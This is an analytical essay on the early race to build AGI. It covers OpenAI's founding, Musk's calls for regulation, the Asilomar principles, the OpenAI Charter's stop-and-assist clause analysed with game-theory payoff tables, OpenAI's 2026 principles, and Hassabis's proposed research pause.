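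The delay had some merit, because a request for rules is more convincing from someone whose own lab would have to follow them, and Altman expected more people to support the letter after it came out. But it also meant entering the race before asking for limits. It is unclear whether the letter ever appeared. The *Complaint* gives a publication date of October 2015 and more than 11,000 signatories, including Stephen Hawking, but this seems to be a different open letter, about research priorities.

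The founders also discussed an internal check. In an October 2015 email, described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), Altman proposed a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. By November the plan was for the bylaws to require OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would sit on the board and elect two outsiders. In his blog post, Altman had wanted outside reviewers and restrictions on how companies developed powerful AI, but this plan covered only release and let insiders choose the outside members.

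OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. Musk had insisted on a funding commitment of $1 billion, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and said he would cover whatever others did not provide. He had given more than $44 million by September 2020, according to his lawyers. This spending is better explained by fear of Google controlling AI than by a wish to slow AI down, which alone would have given him little reason to fund another lab.

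### The fear of a single controller

Altman and Musk gave similar reasons for the new lab in public and in private. In a launch interview with the journalist Steven Levy, Musk said that having many AIs was probably better than having a small number. Altman thought many AIs could contain the few bad ones, as the good majority does in human society. He thought nothing could counteract a single AI that was far more powerful than everything else if it malfunctioned or fell into the wrong hands.

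Musk complained privately that DeepMind wanted to be the one company that controlled AI. In November 2015 he proposed naming the lab "Freemind", as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". In April 2016, responding to criticism from Zuckerberg, he wrote that no single company or person should control AI, and added, "That is why we created OpenAI."

Musk has since given a more personal reason, testifying that OpenAI exists because Page called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). This is doubtful as a full explanation if Page used the word at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, as earlier reporting has it, because Musk had already agreed to Altman's plan in June. The *Complaint* places the exchange in 2013, which would fit better. In a 2025 deposition, Musk said his friendship with Page ended because OpenAI recruited Sutskever from Google.

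The founders also objected to profit as a motive for building AGI. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* treats the profit motive as the problem OpenAI was founded to solve. This objection helps explain why OpenAI was a nonprofit, but wouldn't by itself explain why the new lab needed to build AGI first.

Wanting regulation was compatible with starting a lab. Altman believed nobody could stop AI, and no government was about to regulate it. He thought the first superhuman system would have an enormous effect, and preferred that someone other than Google build it. Someone with those beliefs can campaign for a law and compete until it passes, just as a company can favour a pollution tax before installing cleaner equipment. A leader might do this in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma.

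The complaints about DeepMind fit a contest over leadership better than an assurance game, because they are mostly about control and seldom about carelessness. A player in an assurance game would be reassured to learn that DeepMind was taking great care over safety. Musk and Altman would still have feared one company controlling a safe AGI, so inspections of DeepMind's safety work would not have removed their reason for founding OpenAI.

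That game doesn't fit perfectly either. If the founders believed that many AIs were safer than one, they would not have wanted any single project, even their own, to finish far ahead. But Altman planned to build the first general AI, and a lab that finished first by a wide margin would become the single controller. The founders proposed to prevent this by sharing the technology.

### The objection

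Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?*, on Slate Star Codex, that sharing research would make things worse. He imagined a careful team that would test its AI for as long as safety required and a careless team that cared only about finishing first. The careless team would have the advantage because testing takes time. The careful team could win only if it attracted enough of the best researchers to have time for testing. But if it published its work, the careless team could copy it and skip the testing, so the most careless group in the world would determine how quickly AI was built.

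Alexander thought OpenAI's approach could work if AI improved gradually and was easy to control. Many groups would then have systems of similar strength. But if AI jumped from animal-level to superhuman intelligence within weeks, there would be no time for that balance to form. Altman's plan for distributing AI was therefore weakest in a case he feared and had raised as a possibility in his February post.

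Hassabis sent Musk a link to the essay on 2 January 2016. In his email, which Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reproduces, he warned that open-sourcing AI would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the risk to the world, and he asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to his colleagues, and Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He thought sharing everything was right for now, at least for recruitment. Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's email.

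So the founders had privately accepted part of the criticism within a month of the launch, though the published exchange includes no reply to Hassabis. In March 2016 Brockman also acknowledged, in a reply he drafted to a *Wired* fact-checker, that it might later be better not to share a dangerous technology immediately.

Becoming less open would answer Alexander's argument about copying, but not a broader objection that a second lab creates a race even if it publishes nothing. A close competitor would take away the long lead that was meant to give DeepMind time for safety work.

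On the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone there, and suggested raising pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year each. The next day OpenAI added $100,000 to the $175,000 it had initially offered its founding team. In February 2016 Musk told colleagues to instil "a high sense of urgency", and wrote that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress. By December, two years after he had called for caution at MIT, he was worried that OpenAI would not catch up, and that making it a nonprofit might have been a mistake because people there felt less urgency.

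Altman would reply that the race was coming anyway. Google had two AI laboratories and Facebook had one. Alexander himself had heard from people in the field that competition was increasing, and thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation" by people who had given up on cooperation. In July 2017 Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had around 100,000 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. OpenAI had 600, less than 1% as many, so it probably did not force Google to hurry. By Mallaby's account, DeepMind did not really worry about OpenAI until ChatGPT.

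In those first years, OpenAI seems to have raised researchers' pay more than it sped up research at Google. The objection becomes much stronger after 2022, when OpenAI became a close rival. Any new lab can also argue that someone will build AGI anyway, and each lab that acts on this argument makes it more likely to be true.

### Musk's argument to the governors

Musk made a more detailed case for regulation on 15 July 2017, in a conversation with Nevada governor Brian Sandoval at a meeting of US governors. *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’* (Morris, 2017) described his remarks as a call for swift and decisive government intervention.

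Musk explained his reasoning in the interview transcribed in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*. Governments usually regulate an industry only after many bad things have happened, he said, and AI was too dangerous to wait that long. Companies had to race to build it, he argued, because any company that held back while a competitor went ahead would be crushed. Regulators therefore needed to tell companies to pause and make sure their AI was safe, then let them continue once the regulators were satisfied. They had to do this "for all the teams in the game", or shareholders would ask why their company was not developing AI faster when its competitor was.

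Musk's request is much closer to mutual restraint than Altman's sentence about good and bad guys. He was asking for a rule that would slow everyone, including his own lab, and he explained why no company would slow down alone. His explanation corresponds to the payoff of 0 in the game tables for a careful lab whose rival races. That payoff is the same in the assurance game and the prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell from his argument what he would have done if DeepMind had agreed to pause without a law.

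Musk's warning about shareholders did not apply to OpenAI, which was a nonprofit and had none. By his reasoning, it was freer than Google to take its time, but its leaders were trying to go faster that same week. On 12 July Sutskever had sent Musk a plan that included more than eight times as many graphics processors and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the startup Cerebras. The next day Brockman reported that Musk had told them to do what they needed to do about processors, and that Musk thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure. On 20 July, five days after the speech, Sutskever listed "designing the for-profit structure", which would give OpenAI shareholders, among the lab's next tasks.

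A person who believes that companies must race until a regulator stops them can race without hypocrisy. However, a company does not need an overwhelming advantage to avoid being crushed. Musk told Sandoval that he had exposure to the most advanced AI, but did not mention that he co-chaired a lab competing to build it. Three weeks later, Fortune reported a more modest request from Musk in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017).

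### The same fear inside OpenAI

The plan for a for-profit company raised the question of who would control it. That August, Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis that their one non-negotiable demand was an ironclad agreement that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. They could accept Musk's control for two or three years if it was certain to end. Musk found this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company. He was also holding back his usual quarterly donation of $5 million.

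In September Brockman and Sutskever proposed giving Musk 51.2% of the shares and the other three founders about 11% each. Sutskever suggested that Musk have three board seats and the others one each. Musk wanted to appoint four members, which would have given him a majority instead of a possible tie if the others kept their three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly, and that the board might grow to 16 people if it really was going to decide the fate of the world.

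On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. They told Musk that the proposed structure would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he said he hated the role. They reminded him that OpenAI's purpose was to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". All of them feared that Hassabis could create one, so they argued that it made no sense to build a structure in which Musk could do the same.

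They had doubts about Altman too. They could not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and noted that his reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had not pressed the question of control earlier because they were thinking about their own financial return.

Musk replied within minutes that he had had enough. He told them to either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding it until they committed to staying. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

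The email undermines the idea that a founder's good intentions are enough to prevent control by one person. Sutskever and Brockman wanted a structure that would prevent a dictatorship even if Musk changed his mind, though they did not accuse him of planning one. DeepMind's founders were seeking much the same protection from Google at the time. Google was DeepMind's main funder and Musk was OpenAI's, and neither accepted the limits.

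## 2017 and 2018: written promises at Asilomar and in the OpenAI Charter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference on beneficial AI from 5 to 8 January 2017 at Asilomar, on the California coast. Musk, Altman and Sutskever attended alongside their rivals from DeepMind, eight months before OpenAI's founders quarrelled over who would control AGI. Musk was one of the conference's sponsors. He had also given the institute $10 million in 2015, according to The New York Times' *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (2018).

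*Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) gives the programme and attendance list for the Asilomar conference. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman came from DeepMind, and Altman, Sutskever and Dario Amodei from OpenAI. Musk and Larry Page also attended, although they had stopped speaking to each other. Between them, these people already led, or would later lead, DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Inflection AI, so an agreement among them could have covered much of the later race to build AGI.

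### The Asilomar principles

The conference produced 23 principles for AI research. The fifth of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), titled "Race Avoidance," reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Musk and Hassabis both signed the principles, which now have 5,720 signatures. The other lab leaders attended the conference, but that does not mean they signed.

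The principle is about safety standards, so a lab could follow it and still move as fast as it liked, as long as it did not save time by skimping on safety work. Being careful means something similar in the assurance game, where careful labs may still compete over products and staff. But the principle does not specify any standard or say who should check whether a team has cut corners.

Conn (2017) explains in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* why the institute thought such a principle necessary. The first team to make a breakthrough gets the money, prestige and market power, so every team has a reason to hurry.

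For the same reason, rivals could learn very little from a signature. Labs that intend to race and labs that intend to be careful both want their rivals to be careful, and signing a joint pledge might help persuade them, so both kinds of lab would sign. The pledge could still be of some use inside a lab, where a researcher who wanted more time for testing could point out that the boss had signed it.

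Two later principles concern the last stage before AGI and the period after it. One is that systems that can rapidly improve or copy themselves should be subject to strict safety and control measures. The other is that superintelligence should be "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI could all agree with the second principle because each group believed that its own lab met that description and doubted that the other did. The California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023) repeated the principles, but they remained recommendations.

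### The panel on superintelligence

On 7 January, Hassabis and Musk sat on a nine-person panel about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field. When the moderator, the physicist Max Tegmark, asked whether superintelligence would happen, every panellist said yes, apart from a joke by Musk and a "probably" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to Marketing AI Institute's *What Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom and Demis Hassabis Think*. They disagreed about how soon it would follow human-level AI. Several expected it to take years, but Musk thought it could take only days. If he was right, the labs would have to agree on a pause before any of them reached human level, because they would have no time to negotiate afterwards.

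*AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017) lists "How to slow it down" as one of the topics. Hassabis gave the most concrete answer in the partial transcript in Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight*. He said it would be good for the most capable developers to agree on safety procedures, or perhaps to agree that they needed to verify their systems and that this would take three years.

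Later he named coordination as a core problem. He wanted to avoid a "harmful race to the finish" in which labs cut safety work because it doesn't make a system more capable and may even hold it back. He expected this to be a big issue worldwide, and a hard one once national governments were involved. He also believed people had given too little thought to how many advanced AIs there should be and who would set their goals.

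Hassabis was describing a joint slowdown among several leading labs, a change from the single-project plan, in which DeepMind would have no close rivals to consult. OpenAI had existed for a year by January 2017, so the change may have been forced on him. He did not offer to slow DeepMind down alone or promise that it would join if others agreed. Still, three years is a long time to stop for checks when a competitor might be months behind, and he mentioned it in front of his competitors.

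Bostrom was more pessimistic. He thought it would be great if the final stage went slowly, but could hardly see how it would, because reaching superintelligence first had such large advantages. The one exception was a world with a single developer who could "stop and think". Otherwise, he wanted whoever got there first to have enough of a lead to slow down for a few months. This is the reasoning behind DeepMind's original plan.

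Musk's main concern was who would hold the power. He said humanity was heading for either superintelligence or the end of civilisation, and that a good future required both a faster connection between brains and computers and the "democratization" of AI. Big Think reports that he worried a small group with AI's powers could become dictators, and thought the future would be good if anyone who wanted those powers could have them.

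Musk's remedy makes Hassabis's harder to carry out. A handful of leading labs might agree to spend three years on verification, but if anyone who wants advanced AI can have it, far more people have to keep the agreement, and each has to trust more people to do the same. Hassabis's remedy relies on a few labs that control the technology and coordinate closely, which is roughly what Musk feared.

The transcript also includes an unattributed comment that dangers to the public need regulators, even if regulators are "a bit of a buzz kill". The speaker mentions dealing with car and aircraft regulators all the time, so it was probably Musk, who told US governors much the same that July. The Trustless Computing Association concludes that the panel mostly agreed on an urgent need for international governance. Its own excerpts are less clear, since Ray Kurzweil of Google spoke about the danger of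 totalitarian politics in general, and most of the remarks attributed to Musk are about cyborgs.

### The emails of early 2018

A year later, OpenAI's leaders discussed in private how much losing the race would matter. On 31 January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who ran AI at Tesla, sent Musk a chart of submissions to a leading research conference. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had 20 to 30 each. Within an hour Musk forwarded it to Brockman, Sutskever and Altman and wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He could think of only two ways forward, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and he thought both might be needed. He also refused to support a plan to raise money by selling digital tokens to the public.

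Brockman replied that night, arguing for expanding OpenAI and calling the moral high ground its "biggest tool", according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try to remain a nonprofit and put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," he wrote. He added that OpenAI needed to communicate a "better red than dead" outlook because it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race".

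"Better red than dead" was a Cold War slogan for people who would rather live under communism than die in a nuclear war. Brockman's version replaces communism with a Google victory, so he was ranking a safe AGI built by Google above a race between OpenAI and Google that kills everyone. Someone with that ranking might let a careful rival win. But four months earlier, Brockman and Sutskever had described to Musk the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, which would be a reason to stop Google from winning.

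There are reasons to read the passage cautiously. Brockman put it in a list of ways to keep a reputation, and he used the word "communicate". He was also writing to a donor who had warned about AI for years and might stop giving money. The rest of the email is a plan for going faster, with custom chips, a massive data centre and a staff that would grow from about 40 at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020. He thought OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years, and on that schedule there was little conflict between being careful and being first. However, he wrote this privately and had no obvious need to mention losing at all, so it is better evidence of his views than a press release would be.

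Musk did not answer that part. On 1 February he forwarded a second email from Karpathy, who argued that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete with Google. Karpathy added that if OpenAI kept publishing its research anyway, it might be making things worse, because Google could copy its advances for free. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla, which would serve as its "cash cow". Musk agreed and wrote that Tesla was OpenAI's only hope of rivaling Google, though even then the chance of becoming a counterweight was small.

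*Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) summarizes this exchange as Musk predicting certain failure unless OpenAI merged into Tesla. He did take that position, but a day after the "certain failure" email, when he had read Brockman's reply. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board that month. At a farewell meeting on 20 February, he told the staff to raise billions of dollars a year and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant to the contest with Google at 0%, "Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically.

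Brockman and Musk worried about different kinds of failure. In his email, Brockman allowed that things could go well even if OpenAI lost. Musk, in his emails from those weeks, treated falling behind Google as a disaster in itself, and the only question for him was how to find enough money to prevent it.

### The stop-and-assist clause

On 2 April 2018, Altman sent Musk a draft of the charter that OpenAI planned to publish the following week. Musk replied within the hour, "Sounds fine." The draft's section on long-term safety contained a promise that made Brockman's outlook policy, and OpenAI published that promise unchanged.

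The OpenAI Charter says the company is concerned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore includes a promise, which this report calls the stop-and-assist clause: if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI will settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

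Nearly every term is open to interpretation. OpenAI did not define "value-aligned", though the rest of the Charter suggests that such a project would have to spread AGI's benefits widely and avoid concentrating power. OpenAI's nearest rival in 2018 was DeepMind, and OpenAI's founders had set up their lab because they did not trust Google or Hassabis with AGI. If they still felt that way, they would not have considered DeepMind value-aligned, however close it came to building AGI.

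The Charter sets no threshold for "safety-conscious" either. The term could mean that a project employs a safety team, or that it would delay a launch for a year if the team asked. Brockman had just agreed with Musk that some institutions' safety work was a fig leaf. The term therefore excludes some rivals that talk about safety, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell which ones.

The other project must also come close to AGI "before we do". This is clear enough if that project is far ahead. But suppose OpenAI and two other labs each have a 60% chance of succeeding within two years. All three meet the Charter's example trigger, and none is plainly ahead. In this down-to-the-wire race, which Brockman described, the clause doesn't determine who should stop. Even if all three labs had made the same promise, they would still need to choose a leader, the same problem as in the contest over leadership.

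The two-year trigger is the most precise part, although the words "typical" and "might" make it an example instead of a rule. Applying it requires estimating the rival's chance of success, usually without seeing its best systems. "Success" presumably means building AGI, which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The April draft had "creative work". Dropping "creative" may have delayed the trigger, since an AI that could write, design and program better than people might meet the earlier definition before it could outperform them at most other work.

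The Charter doesn't name who decides. OpenAI's board would have been the natural choice. The rival, governments and the public had no right to demand a decision.

"Assist" could mean sending researchers, lending computers, sharing unpublished results or handing over the whole organisation. "Stop competing" could mean ending work on AGI while continuing to sell less advanced products. OpenAI planned to settle these points by agreement, so the rival would have to want the help, and a lab that feared losing its secrets might refuse.

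OpenAI gave a more demanding interpretation of its commitment in March 2019, when it created a company that limited investors' profits. The draft announcement described OpenAI as willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, "even if it means reduced or zero payouts to investors". Investors and employees had to sign documents accepting that the company's duty to the Charter came before their financial stakes. Board members with such stakes could not vote when investors' interests conflicted with the mission.

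This is the best evidence that OpenAI took the promise seriously. It was about to seek billions of dollars, and it told potential investors that it might one day help a competitor build AGI first. The documents made it harder for an investor to complain if OpenAI kept its promise. But they did not require OpenAI to decide that any rival qualified for its help, and if none did, the first investors could still make up to 100 times their money.

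### What the promise would do if a rival believed it

In a hypothetical race with the payoffs of the assurance game, a rival lab is slightly ahead of OpenAI and fears that if it takes time for safety work, OpenAI will overtake it. A believable promise from OpenAI to stop racing removes that fear only if OpenAI judges the rival to be careful, because otherwise OpenAI will keep racing. The table shows the rival's payoffs.

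| | OpenAI keeps its promise | OpenAI breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival is careful** | 4 | 0 |
| **Rival races openly** | 2 | 2 |
| **Rival races but passes as careful** | 3 | 2 |

Let *s* be the probability the rival assigns to OpenAI keeping its word. Being careful earns the rival 4*s* on average. If OpenAI can always recognise a lab that is racing, racing earns 2, so the rival does better by being careful when *s* is above 1/2. In the original game, the rival needed to be two-thirds sure that OpenAI would be careful. The promise lowers the threshold because a lab that races can no longer hope that OpenAI will stay careful.

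The effect is larger if the rival has the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, where racing against a careful competitor earns 5 and no amount of trust makes care worthwhile. The rival can earn that 5 only if OpenAI stops, and OpenAI won't stop for a lab that is openly racing. The rival must therefore choose between 4*s* and 2, and care is again the better choice when *s* is above 1/2. Without the condition that the rival be safety-conscious, OpenAI's promise could not achieve this, because the rival could still earn 5 by racing.

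That advantage disappears if a racing lab can pass as careful. In the assurance game, a lab that pretends successfully gets 3*s* + 2(1 − *s*), or *s* + 2, and the threshold returns to 2/3. In the prisoner's dilemma it gets 3*s* + 2, which is always more than 4*s*. OpenAI offered no published test of what counted as safety-conscious and no way to inspect a rival's work, which together would have made the clause far more useful.

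The table leaves out the value of OpenAI's help. If its researchers and computers raised the careful rival's payoff from 4 to 5, the rival would need to be only 40% sure that OpenAI would keep its promise. But because the help would go to whichever qualifying lab came close to AGI first, the promise might encourage labs to hurry through the earlier stages. The clause also bound only OpenAI, so a leader with four competitors, including OpenAI, would still have to worry about the other three.

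### Why a rival need not believe it

The promise was easy to make in 2018, but keeping it would require OpenAI to give up the race when AGI looked close and its investors expected their largest returns. If OpenAI had the payoffs of a player in an assurance game, it would want to stop anyway. If it had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, it would do better by continuing, and its leaders would have every reason to decide that the rival was not quite value-aligned or not quite close enough. The clause would therefore be credible mainly to rivals that already trusted OpenAI's motives.

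OpenAI's weak position in 2018 can be read in two ways. A lab that expects to lose gives up little by promising to help the winner, and might even gain a share in a project it could not have built, but it is also the lab most likely to have to keep that promise. Musk estimated that OpenAI had no chance of staying relevant without far more money, in which case the clause would probably have applied. After OpenAI took the lead with ChatGPT, the clause became less likely to apply, but honoring it would have meant giving up much more.

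The promise also had immediate benefits for OpenAI. Brockman had called the moral high ground the lab's biggest tool, and he said it lost recruits almost only over pay. A public commitment to put safety ahead of winning could attract researchers who might otherwise have taken more money from Google. Even an insincere lab would therefore have had a reason to publish the promise, though this doesn't show that OpenAI was insincere.

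### The cutting edge

But in the Charter's next section, OpenAI wrote that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's effects on society, because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. The two commitments don't contradict each other outright, since OpenAI could compete as hard as possible until a qualifying rival pulled ahead and then stop competing.

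In practice, though, a lab that keeps the first commitment is less likely to have to act on the second. A lab at the cutting edge is rarely far enough behind for a rival to come close to AGI "before we do". It also helps create the close race that the clause was meant to prevent, in which the leader has less time for safety. And people who have spent years trying to be first are poorly placed to judge, in the final months, that another lab deserves to win.

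There is a serious argument for a lab to stay near the front, though it doesn't require being first. A lab with no advanced systems may have little influence over labs that have them, and its safety research may concern models that nobody uses anymore. OpenAI could also hardly "assist" a leading project if it had nothing the leader needed.

The Charter also made the promise harder for outsiders to monitor. OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing in the future, although it wanted to share more safety, policy and standards research. With less published research, rivals would know less about how close OpenAI was to AGI, so it would be harder for them to tell whether they were ahead.

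### The case that the trigger had been met

OpenAI continued to cite the clause, including in a February 2023 essay about its plans for AGI. By the spring of 2026, one could reasonably argue that it was time for OpenAI to act on the clause by assisting Anthropic.

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to start a lab that put safety at the centre of its public identity. Amodei had written in 2024 that AI more capable than Nobel prize winners in most relevant fields could arrive as early as 2026, well inside a two-year window. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI commercially. In April 2026 it was worth $800 billion, about as much as OpenAI (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*).

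In February, Anthropic also refused on principle to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for the military. The government responded by labelling it a supply chain risk and ordering federal agencies to stop using its models. OpenAI did not come to Anthropic's aid, and on 28 February it signed its own deal with the Department of War. If Anthropic was the kind of project the Charter describes, OpenAI was competing with it when it might have been assisting it.

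The case has several weak points. Amodei wrote that such AI "could" come by 2026 but might take much longer, so he was not giving it better-than-even odds. Equal valuations are evidence about expected profits, but only weak evidence of which lab is closer to AGI. Even if Anthropic had a better-than-even chance, it would also have to be ahead of OpenAI, whose leaders presumably thought they would get there first. The dispute over military use might show that Anthropic was value-aligned, or that the two companies' values had diverged too far for OpenAI to regard it that way.

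Under the clause's wording, OpenAI could deny that the condition had been met, and no outsider could prove otherwise. The clause's purpose is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI had been worried about a late-stage race that left too little time for safety, and in 2026 it was in a close race with a safety-focused lab. If OpenAI can decline to apply the promise in that situation, it gives a careful rival very little protection.

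### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The promise to stop competing and assist another project is not among them, and Altman does not mention the Charter.

In the closest passage, under resilience, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to make sure that they have sufficiently solved serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". He doesn't give even an example of what would trigger such a period, and "we expect" is weaker than "we commit".

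The 2026 passage is broader in some respects. The Charter's clause applied only if a rival was ahead, so it never required OpenAI to slow down while leading. The new passage covers OpenAI's own work whatever its position, includes governments, and allows several labs to wait together without any of them giving up its project. That is closer to what a player in an assurance game would propose, and to what Hassabis suggested at Asilomar. Under the old clause, OpenAI would concede the contest for leadership so that a single project could proceed carefully. Under Altman's new version, it would accept a delay without conceding.

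Many readers noticed the omission. *Their principles*, a commentary on the new statement, called the old clause a promise "to lose on purpose if losing was the safer outcome". It counted 12 mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the new statement, and contrasted the old "we commit" with the new "we envision". The count fairly reflects the change in emphasis, but the contrast between verbs is overstated, since Altman also writes that OpenAI "will resist" the concentration of power. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) suggested that OpenAI may have taken this stand in response to political pressure and the prospect of regulation.

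There may also be a principled reason for dropping the clause. Earlier that month, Desmarais reports, Altman wrote on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. Anyone who sees a single controller as the greatest danger has a reason not to pool the leading labs' talent and computers in one project, even a careful one. However, the Charter also warns against concentrated power, and it treats the requirement that the project be value-aligned as an adequate safeguard. Altman doesn't explain whether he changed his mind about this, or why.

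Under adaptability, Altman promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The statement falls short of that standard because it doesn't mention that OpenAI had once promised, in its Charter, to stand aside. Altman does give one example of a changed view, saying that OpenAI's worry about releasing GPT-2, its 2019 language model, was misplaced.

The evidence does not quite support reports that OpenAI has abandoned the clause. On 24 June 2026, two months after the new principles, the Charter was still on OpenAI's website with the promise intact, and OpenAI had not marked it as historical. Its introduction still described it as the principles "we use to execute on OpenAI's mission". But in its public policy agenda, published on 3 June, OpenAI (2026) wrote that Altman's five principles were the core principles that guided its work. A separate policy page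 also lists those five as OpenAI's guiding principles.

OpenAI has left the Charter in place, and the new statement does not repeal it. But OpenAI appears to be working from the newer list and has not explained which document would prevail if they conflicted. The Charter's promise therefore gives a rival deciding whether to use its lead for safety work less assurance than it did in 2018.

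## 2018 to 2022: Hassabis's proposed pause and the restraint labs showed

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing if a careful rival came close to AGI first. On 15 March 2022, Hassabis suggested a pause that did not depend on who was ahead. He was speaking in *The promise of AI with Demis Hassabis*, the last episode of a podcast series that DeepMind commissioned and the mathematician Hannah Fry presented.

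### The podcast exchange

Fry first asked when AGI might arrive, and Hassabis said he wouldn't be very surprised to see it in the next decade or two. He expected gradual progress and then a threshold, with a middle zone before it in which AI would start "feeling interesting and strange". No system he had worked with gave him any sense of awareness yet. He named three signs to look out for:

- The AI comes up with a truly original idea.
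- It creates a new scientific theory that ends up holding.
- It thinks of a problem of its own that it wants to solve.

Later Fry asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to "hit pause" at any point. "Potentially," Hassabis answered. He said he had always imagined that as AI approached the gray zone, the best thing might be to stop pushing up the systems' performance. Researchers could then analyse them in minute detail, and perhaps "even prove things mathematically" about them, to learn what they could and couldn't do.

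Hassabis thought all the world's greatest minds should work on the problem at that point. He had already raised the idea with Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians. He argued that the problem was more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He called the gathering his dream of "Avengers assembled", after the film superheroes.

This was more specific than anything he had said at Asilomar in 2017, where he suggested that the leading developers might agree to spend three years verifying their systems. He now described roughly what would trigger a pause and what work would be done during it. But in his answer to Fry he did not mention an agreement between developers, which had been central to the Asilomar version.

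### What Hassabis left open

Fry had asked about DeepMind, but Hassabis replied about "these systems" in general. He might have meant that DeepMind would pause alone or that every leading lab should pause together. If DeepMind paused alone, a competitor a few months behind would welcome the chance to catch up, whereas a joint pause would require that competitor to stop too. Hassabis also didn't say what DeepMind would do if others carried on.

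He didn't say who would decide when the gray zone had begun, and people could disagree about whether his signs had appeared. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that startled professional players. Some people would call that move a truly original idea, but Hassabis evidently didn't think it had brought AI into the gray zone. A scientific theory can also take years to confirm. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, and astronomers first tested its prediction about starlight during an eclipse in 1919. If AI progress is fast, a lab that waits for a theory to be confirmed could reach AGI first.

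The end of the pause is just as hard to define. To prove something about a system, researchers first have to state it exactly, and "This system will not harm people" is not exact enough. They can sometimes prove that a small neural network's output will stay within a given range for a given set of inputs, but any proof holds only under the conditions it assumes. Mathematicians might establish some useful limits, but somebody would still have to decide whether those were good enough to resume work.

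It was also unclear whether Hassabis had the authority to pause. His talks with Google about more independence had already failed. Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, chaired an internal ethics committee that referred its disagreements to DeepMind's executives. When TIME asked her for a January 2023 profile what would happen if those executives disagreed with Alphabet, she would say only, "We haven't had that issue yet." Hassabis would not confirm that the ethics board from the 2014 sale existed, because the matter was confidential. A rival therefore could not tell whether DeepMind could keep up a pause that Google opposed.

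One objection to waiting for the pause is that if the work is more pressing than the Riemann hypothesis, the great minds should start now. Hassabis had given a partial answer four years earlier in *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018), a book of interviews with AI researchers. He argued that safety research makes the most progress by combining theory and experiment, and that systems worth experimenting on had only just appeared. On this view, a pause that came too early would leave the scientists with little to study. However, he also said that some long-term problems were so hard that researchers should think about them well before they needed the answers, which is a reason to start that work before the pause.

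### Hassabis's other interviews

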